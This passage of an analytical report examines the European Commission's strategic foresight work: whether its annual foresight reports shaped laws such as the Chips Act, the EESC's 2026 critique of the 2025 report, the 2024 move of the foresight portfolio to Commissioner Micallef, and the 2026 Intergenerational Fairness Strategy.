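The written evidence was closer to ordinary lobbying. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in its *Call for evidence for the EU’s Strategic Foresight Report 2026* that the EU should use access to its large market to secure supplies of advanced AI models and computing power, and should lead research and diplomacy on solar geoengineering. The submission refers repeatedly to the centre's own projects. Such submissions may still have some influence, as the Commission cited a paper by the centre on AI and jobs in its 2025 report.

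### Did the reports lead to new laws?

The Commission says the reports inspired specific measures, including two of the most important industrial laws of von der Leyen's first term. These are the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production in Europe, and the Critical Raw Materials Act, which sets targets for mining, processing and recycling such materials in the EU.

There is only weak evidence that the 2021 report, on the EU's capacity and freedom to act, prompted the Chips Act. Von der Leyen announced the Act on 15 September 2021, a week after the College adopted the report. The Commission had already set a target that March for Europe to make a fifth of the world's semiconductors by value by 2030, and European car factories were standing idle for lack of chips. The report may have helped officials explain why the problem would outlast the immediate shortage, but it is hard to believe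 that they needed it to discover the problem.

The case that foresight influenced policy is stronger for the Critical Raw Materials Act, which the Commission proposed in March 2023. The 2020 report had warned about dependence on foreign suppliers two and a half years earlier. But the Commission had kept a list of critical raw materials since 2011, and a few days before the 2020 report it adopted a communication on raw materials that drew on a separate foresight study of the technologies and industries that use them. The Commission could reasonably say that foresight informed its raw materials policy, but mainly through that specialised study rather than the annual reports. Russia's invasion of Ukraine later gave governments a much more urgent reason to worry about their suppliers.

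The reports could plausibly have influenced laws without leaving clear evidence. The officials who prepare them talk to those who draft laws, and a year of discussing scarce minerals may change what both groups consider urgent. This would explain why the Commission can name the laws but struggles to point to particular provisions. However, the same pattern would appear if the reports simply described what other departments were already planning.

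Telling the two apart would require a case in which a report recommended something the Commission had not planned but later did. The 2025 edition offers few candidates. In it, the Commission recommends completing the Savings and Investments Union, its existing plan to channel household savings into European companies, and praises its own plans for large AI computing centres. It also says foresight is "embedded" in its policymaking, but gives no example of a decision that foresight changed.

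### The Committee's opinion of March 2026

The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, reached a similar view of the 2025 report. The Committee welcomed the report in its opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), but found it "too close to existing political trajectories". It adopted the opinion on 18 March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with 3 abstentions.

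The Committee objected mainly to the method. Megatrends such as ageing and climate change mostly continue what is already happening, so a report built around them will tend to miss sudden breaks. The Committee wanted future reports to include a small set of sharply different scenarios, for example one optimistic, one pessimistic and one highly disruptive. It wanted the Commission to then test its proposals against these scenarios, for instance by checking whether its plan for technological independence would still work if a few technology companies became far more powerful than they are today.

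It also asked the Commission to document how it had identified and challenged its assumptions, which tools it had used, and how it had built its scenarios and tested its policies. This may be the most useful request in the opinion, and it would take little work. Outsiders could then check whether a scenario had changed a recommendation, which they cannot do now.

The Committee was less consistent on measurement. It called for common, verifiable EU-wide metrics of resilience so that the Commission could compare member states, but warned that overly strict metrics would create more paperwork. It did not mention the resilience dashboards, a very similar idea that the Commission had proposed in 2020.

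Some of the other requests are hard to reconcile with the main criticism. The Committee wanted more attention to small businesses, family firms and labour migration, and urged the rapid completion of the Savings and Investments Union. These may be good causes, and several matter to the Committee's members, but the Savings and Investments Union is already Commission policy, so more support for it would bring the next report closer to current politics. The Committee had a better case when it asked the Commission to consider what would happen if the EU failed to develop important technologies or to admit new members.

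The advice also came late. The Commission formally asked for the opinion on 14 January 2026, four months after publishing the report, and the Committee voted eight weeks after the call for evidence for the next edition closed. The Committee proposed a permanent arrangement for feeding its views into the Commission's work. In its opinion on the 2022 report, it had already asked to take part from the beginning.

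The European Economic and Social Committee's web page *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* summarises the Committee's opinion and lists a follow-up from the Commission. The Commission had largely conceded the point about scenarios before the Committee raised it, having promised in September 2025 to explore alternative futures from 2026. It had not promised to publish how it tests its policies against them.

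## The transfer of foresight to Glenn Micallef in December 2024

The 2025 report was the first under Glenn Micallef, who had taken over foresight from Šefčovič nine months earlier. Few of the people who lobbied von der Leyen about the foresight role in 2024 had wanted one like Micallef's.

### What advocates wanted in 2024

At a hearing in Brussels on 5 February 2024, the European Economic and Social Committee (2024) called for the next Commission to keep a Vice-President for foresight. It argued that having one person in the role had made EU policymaking more forward-looking and had given civil society organisations a say from the start. The Committee represents such organisations, so it was partly arguing for its own access. Its main example of influence was the 2023 foresight report, which dealt with wellbeing after the Committee had asked for more attention to social questions.

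The ZOE Institute, a think tank in Cologne, wanted a more powerful post. *A proposal for An Executive Vice-President for Future Generations & Foresight* (Dirth, Miller and colleagues, 2024) described an executive vice-president who would use foresight to prepare the work programme and the budget. The vice-president would also issue guidance on how far ahead impact assessments should look, and take up complaints from citizens who thought an EU policy was harming future generations.

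Parts of the plan were unrealistic. The new office would "define and enforce binding targets" for the European Semester (the EU's yearly review of national economic policies), but no Commissioner could do that alone. Dirth and colleagues also wanted a foresight network across the Commission's departments within a year. The Commission already had one, though perhaps it was not very visible from outside.

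The Future Generations Initiative, a coalition of civil society groups, cared more about legal rights and access to information. It sent von der Leyen its own proposed mission letter for the post, which would let the Commissioner request information from every department. The Commissioner's main task would be to lead work on a joint declaration by the EU institutions on the rights of future generations. The European Policy Centre commentary put more emphasis on staff than on politicians, proposing a permanent foresight directorate attached to the Secretariat-General.

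Von der Leyen adopted the campaigners' subject but did not give it the rank they wanted. In July 2024 she promised a Commissioner whose duties would include "ensuring intergenerational fairness" (Silk, 2024, *In it for the long haul*). On 17 September she nominated Micallef, a 35-year-old who had advised Malta's Prime Minister on EU affairs. Parliament approved the new College on 27 November (Zeng and Winzer, 2024, *A New Chapter for Intergenerational Fairness*), and the College took office on 1 December.

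### Micallef's mandate

Micallef is the Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport. As Laaninen (2024) noted for Parliament's research service, he is the first Commissioner with a specific duty to ensure fairness between generations. Šefčovič's previous title included the word "foresight", but no current Commissioner's title does.

In Micallef's mission letter, von der Leyen asked him to make sure that the EU takes decisions with future generations in mind, and added: "You should use a strategic foresight approach to look at challenges in this regard" (quoted in MaltaToday's *Glenn's mission*). She also asked him to take forward the Commission's existing foresight work, which the European Commission's *Glenn Micallef* page describes as identifying "trends, research and technology developments that will have an impact on future generations".

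This is close to Šefčovič's 2019 instructions but broader in one useful way. An impact can be harmful, so Micallef's task covers risks as well as opportunities. But neither MaltaToday's article nor the Commission's page mentions the annual report or the work programme. *Intergenerational Fairness in the EU* (2025), a ZOE Institute paper, says the letter "leaves a lot open".

Before Micallef's hearing, Parliament's Culture and Education Committee sent him written questions about youth policy, social media, the arts and sport, but none about foresight. He raised it himself when the Employment Committee asked how he would include all generations in society. In the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate Glenn Micallef*, he promised to support "mainstreaming of the use of strategic foresight across the Commission", which he said would help the EU prepare for risks and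 use opportunities that might arise for future generations. He also offered to use foresight in other Commissioners' policy work, but named no method, deadline or policy.

His opening statement on 4 November 2024 was no more specific. According to the European Parliament's *Hearing of Glenn Micallef, Commissioner-designate* (2024), he said he would use "all the possible tools offered by foresight" to promote intergenerational fairness. Some of Šefčovič's 2019 promises had at least been easy to check. Micallef's firmest commitments concerned young people. The main one was the "youth check", under which the Commission screens the major initiatives in its work programme for their relevance to young people and consults young people where relevant.

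### Where Šefčovič's other tasks went

Šefčovič stayed in the College with a much larger economic portfolio. In a letter of 17 September 2024, published by the European Commission (2024), von der Leyen made him Commissioner for Trade and Economic Security and for Interinstitutional Relations and Transparency. She gave him no foresight task, and although she told him to follow better regulation principles in his own proposals, she did not put him in charge of the work on them.

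Responsibility for better regulation seems to have gone to Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner for Economy and Productivity, who also deals with implementation and simplification. The indirect evidence for this is Micallef's statement to Parliament that he would work with the holder of that post to make full use of better regulation tools in the youth check.

| Subject | 2019 to 2024 | Since December 2024 |
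|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Šefčovič | Micallef |
| Better regulation | Šefčovič | Probably Dombrovskis |
| Interinstitutional relations | Šefčovič | Šefčovič |
| Support for the work programme | Šefčovič | No clear successor |
| Preparedness | Not part of Šefčovič's foresight portfolio | Roxana Mînzatu and Hadja Lahbib |

Support for the work programme is the hardest task to trace. The Joint Research Centre still says that the foresight reports inform the programme, but this describes how officials use the reports and does not show that a particular politician is responsible for that support.

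Preparedness is a newer subject that overlaps with foresight. Mînzatu became Executive Vice-President for People, Skills and Preparedness, and Lahbib became Commissioner for Preparedness, Crisis Management and Equality. In the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate Hadja Lahbib*, she promised an approach covering all hazards and involving the whole of society.

A preparedness team might ask how hospitals would cope with a ten-day power cut, and then buy generators. A foresight team might ask what would make such a power cut more likely in 2040, or whether hospitals will still treat most patients on site by then. The two kinds of work are easy to combine, and the EU needs both. Šefčovič thought political leaders had failed to discuss warnings before the pandemic, and Lahbib is now as responsible as Micallef for getting them to discuss the next one.

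This overlap explains why accounts of the new arrangement differ. The Commission names Micallef as the member responsible for foresight. *Anticipatory governance and foresight during the mandate of the European Commission 2024–2029*, a review written for Lithuania and published by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, describes the foresight portfolio as "more fragmented" than before. It also describes Micallef as directly in charge, but places parts of the subject in the portfolios for resilience, preparedness, science and research. It mentions Andrius Kubilius, the Commissioner for Defence and Space, who had to draft a White Paper on the future of European defence.

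Both descriptions are accurate, but the one in the review is less informative than it looks, because most Commissioners deal with the future in some way. Frans Timmermans had a climate target for 2050 when Šefčovič was in charge of foresight, but that did not make foresight part of Timmermans's portfolio. Micallef is the Commissioner responsible for foresight, so a member of Parliament would ask him why a foresight report was late.

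### Was foresight downgraded?

The first argument that von der Leyen downgraded foresight is that Micallef, an ordinary Commissioner, ranks lower than Šefčovič, who was a Vice-President and, from 2023, an Executive Vice-President. According to an opinion piece on the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru, advocates had hoped for a Vice-President and got "the most junior member" of the Commission.

This comparison leaves out a change across the College. In 2024 von der Leyen dropped the ordinary Vice-Presidents and kept only Executive Vice-Presidents and the EU's foreign policy chief, who is a Vice-President under the treaties. Šefčovič lost the title, although he took over trade, one of the subjects on which the Commission has most power. Von der Leyen also told her nominees that every member of the College "is equal", which is true of their votes.

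The reporting lines are better evidence of a downgrading. In 2019 Šefčovič worked under von der Leyen's guidance, and he still reports directly to her on interinstitutional relations. Micallef works under Mînzatu's guidance, according to MaltaToday, which mentions no exception for foresight. The commissioner responsible for foresight therefore apparently no longer reports directly to the President.

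Micallef also has to produce strategies for culture and sport and an action plan against cyberbullying, and he shares responsibility for the EU's strategy on children's rights. The department for education, youth, sport and culture supports him, and its daily business will tend to take up his time. Šefčovič had no department of his own in 2019, so he had fewer such distractions, although by his last year in charge of foresight he was also running the Green Deal.

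The separation of foresight from better regulation matters more than the title. To get foresight into the rules for preparing laws, Micallef has to persuade a colleague whose main concerns are growth and simpler laws.

The better regulation rules have included foresight since 2021 and stayed in force when Šefčovič left. Combining foresight and better regulation in one portfolio had also achieved less than its supporters might have hoped. Dirth and colleagues cite an analysis by Parliament's research service, which found that officials generally used foresight in impact assessments only to define the problem, and almost exclusively for climate, environment and energy policies. However, the main text of the 2026 revision of better regulation does not mention foresight. Šefčovič might not have prevented this, as he also had to cut red tape, but a Commissioner responsible for both subjects would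 have found the omission harder to explain.

The complaint that foresight has been dispersed is weaker. The Secretariat-General still coordinates it and the JRC still supplies the methods, whichever Commissioners take an interest. The annual reports resumed in 2025 after a missed year. If foresight is supposed to inform all policies, it should appear in several portfolios, and the EPTA review concludes that its role "is not diminishing". The risk is that preparedness, which involves visible emergencies and equipment, will get the attention and foresight will be left with subjects that seem less urgent.

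Foresight also gained a declared purpose in 2024, fairness between generations. Officials can use scenarios to explore what might happen, but not to decide whose interests should count. For example, the EU sets many fishing quotas, and a high quota helps today's crews but may leave fewer fish for crews in 2050. A foresight team can explore how stocks would fare in warmer seas, and a commitment to fairness between generations gives officials a reason to care about the later crews.

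This purpose risks narrowing to youth policy. The Good Lobby, a campaign group in the coalition that had written to von der Leyen, warned in *An EU Commissioner for intergenerational fairness* (2024) that policymakers often group young people and future generations together, although their interests can differ. Twenty-year-olds can tell the Commission what they think of a plan to bury nuclear waste, but most of the people who will live near the waste have not been born. The youth check does nothing for those people, so foresight has to take their interests into account.

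On balance, foresight lost political weight in 2024, mainly because it moved further from the President and from the rules for making laws, but it kept its staff and its place in the administration.

### The Intergenerational Fairness Strategy of March 2026

Micallef's main task under the new mandate was to prepare a strategy on intergenerational fairness, which the Commission issued on 5 March 2026 after consulting a panel of citizens. The *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) presents foresight, alongside impact assessments and public consultations, as a tool for weighing trade-offs and finding risks early. The Commission says that fairness between generations should guide all its policies and spending, and that it is not a new policy field.

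It announced six actions on policymaking, two of which concern foresight directly:

- It will publish a "Future Oriented Policymaking package" in several languages, to help public administrations in the member states learn to think about different futures.
- It will "reinforce the use of strategic foresight in policymaking". Its one example is support for the Futures Balance Tool, an AI tool for forward-looking policy analysis that was still in development with the UN Beyond Lab.

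In the strategy, the Commission also promises to promote "participatory foresight", in which citizens help explore possible futures, and to compile an index of intergenerational fairness. It will report on progress in early 2028.

At the launch, Micallef called the strategy a clear commitment to embed foresight and fairness across policies, and said the goal was to make this "the default approach", according to the European Commission (2026). The six actions are much more modest. None would require a department to test a proposal against scenarios, or to publish the results of such a test. The training package is for national officials, not the Commission's own. The AI tool could help people with no foresight training examine the long-term effects of a policy, but it could also make it easy to attach a few pages of analysis to a finished proposal.

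The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, a German think tank, points out in *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) that the strategy is not binding, although such documents often lead to later laws and programmes. It thinks the actions on policymaking point in the right direction, but notes that foresight and impact assessments already existed and that their "practical influence has remained limited". It also regrets that the Commission left out the citizens' panel's most ambitious request, for an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness with two chambers. Such a council could have examined, from outside the Commission, whether foresight had changed any decisions.

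The foundation's point about powers is more awkward for Micallef, because national governments control most of the policies that move money between generations, including taxes, pensions and much of housing. Even if the Commission publishes excellent scenarios of an ageing Europe, it has little say over who pays for ageing. Foresight has a better chance of influencing policy on climate, the single market and digital technology, where the EU has far more power.

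The Good Lobby's *Europe’s first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) criticised the strategy for relying on familiar tools and not defining intergenerational fairness clearly. It also said the Commission had missed an opportunity by not addressing the coming revision of better regulation, which it considered one of the most concrete ways to get long-term thinking into EU laws. The Good Lobby published the paper on 23 March, five weeks before the Commission adopted the revision.

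Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, judges the Commission more favourably. He credits it with moving "relatively quickly from principle to policy" while the UN's most visible institutional commitment to future generations has stalled. This judgment is fair as a comparison with the UN.

Micallef still held the portfolio in the second half of 2026. His page on the Commission's website lists foresight as the last of his six tasks, and his calendar includes a youth conference under Ireland's presidency of the Council, which began in July. The arrangement may not last until 2029. Von der Leyen said in her September 2024 letter to Šefčovič that she would review the structure of the College and each member's mission to fit the EU's next long-term budget, which is due to start in 2028.
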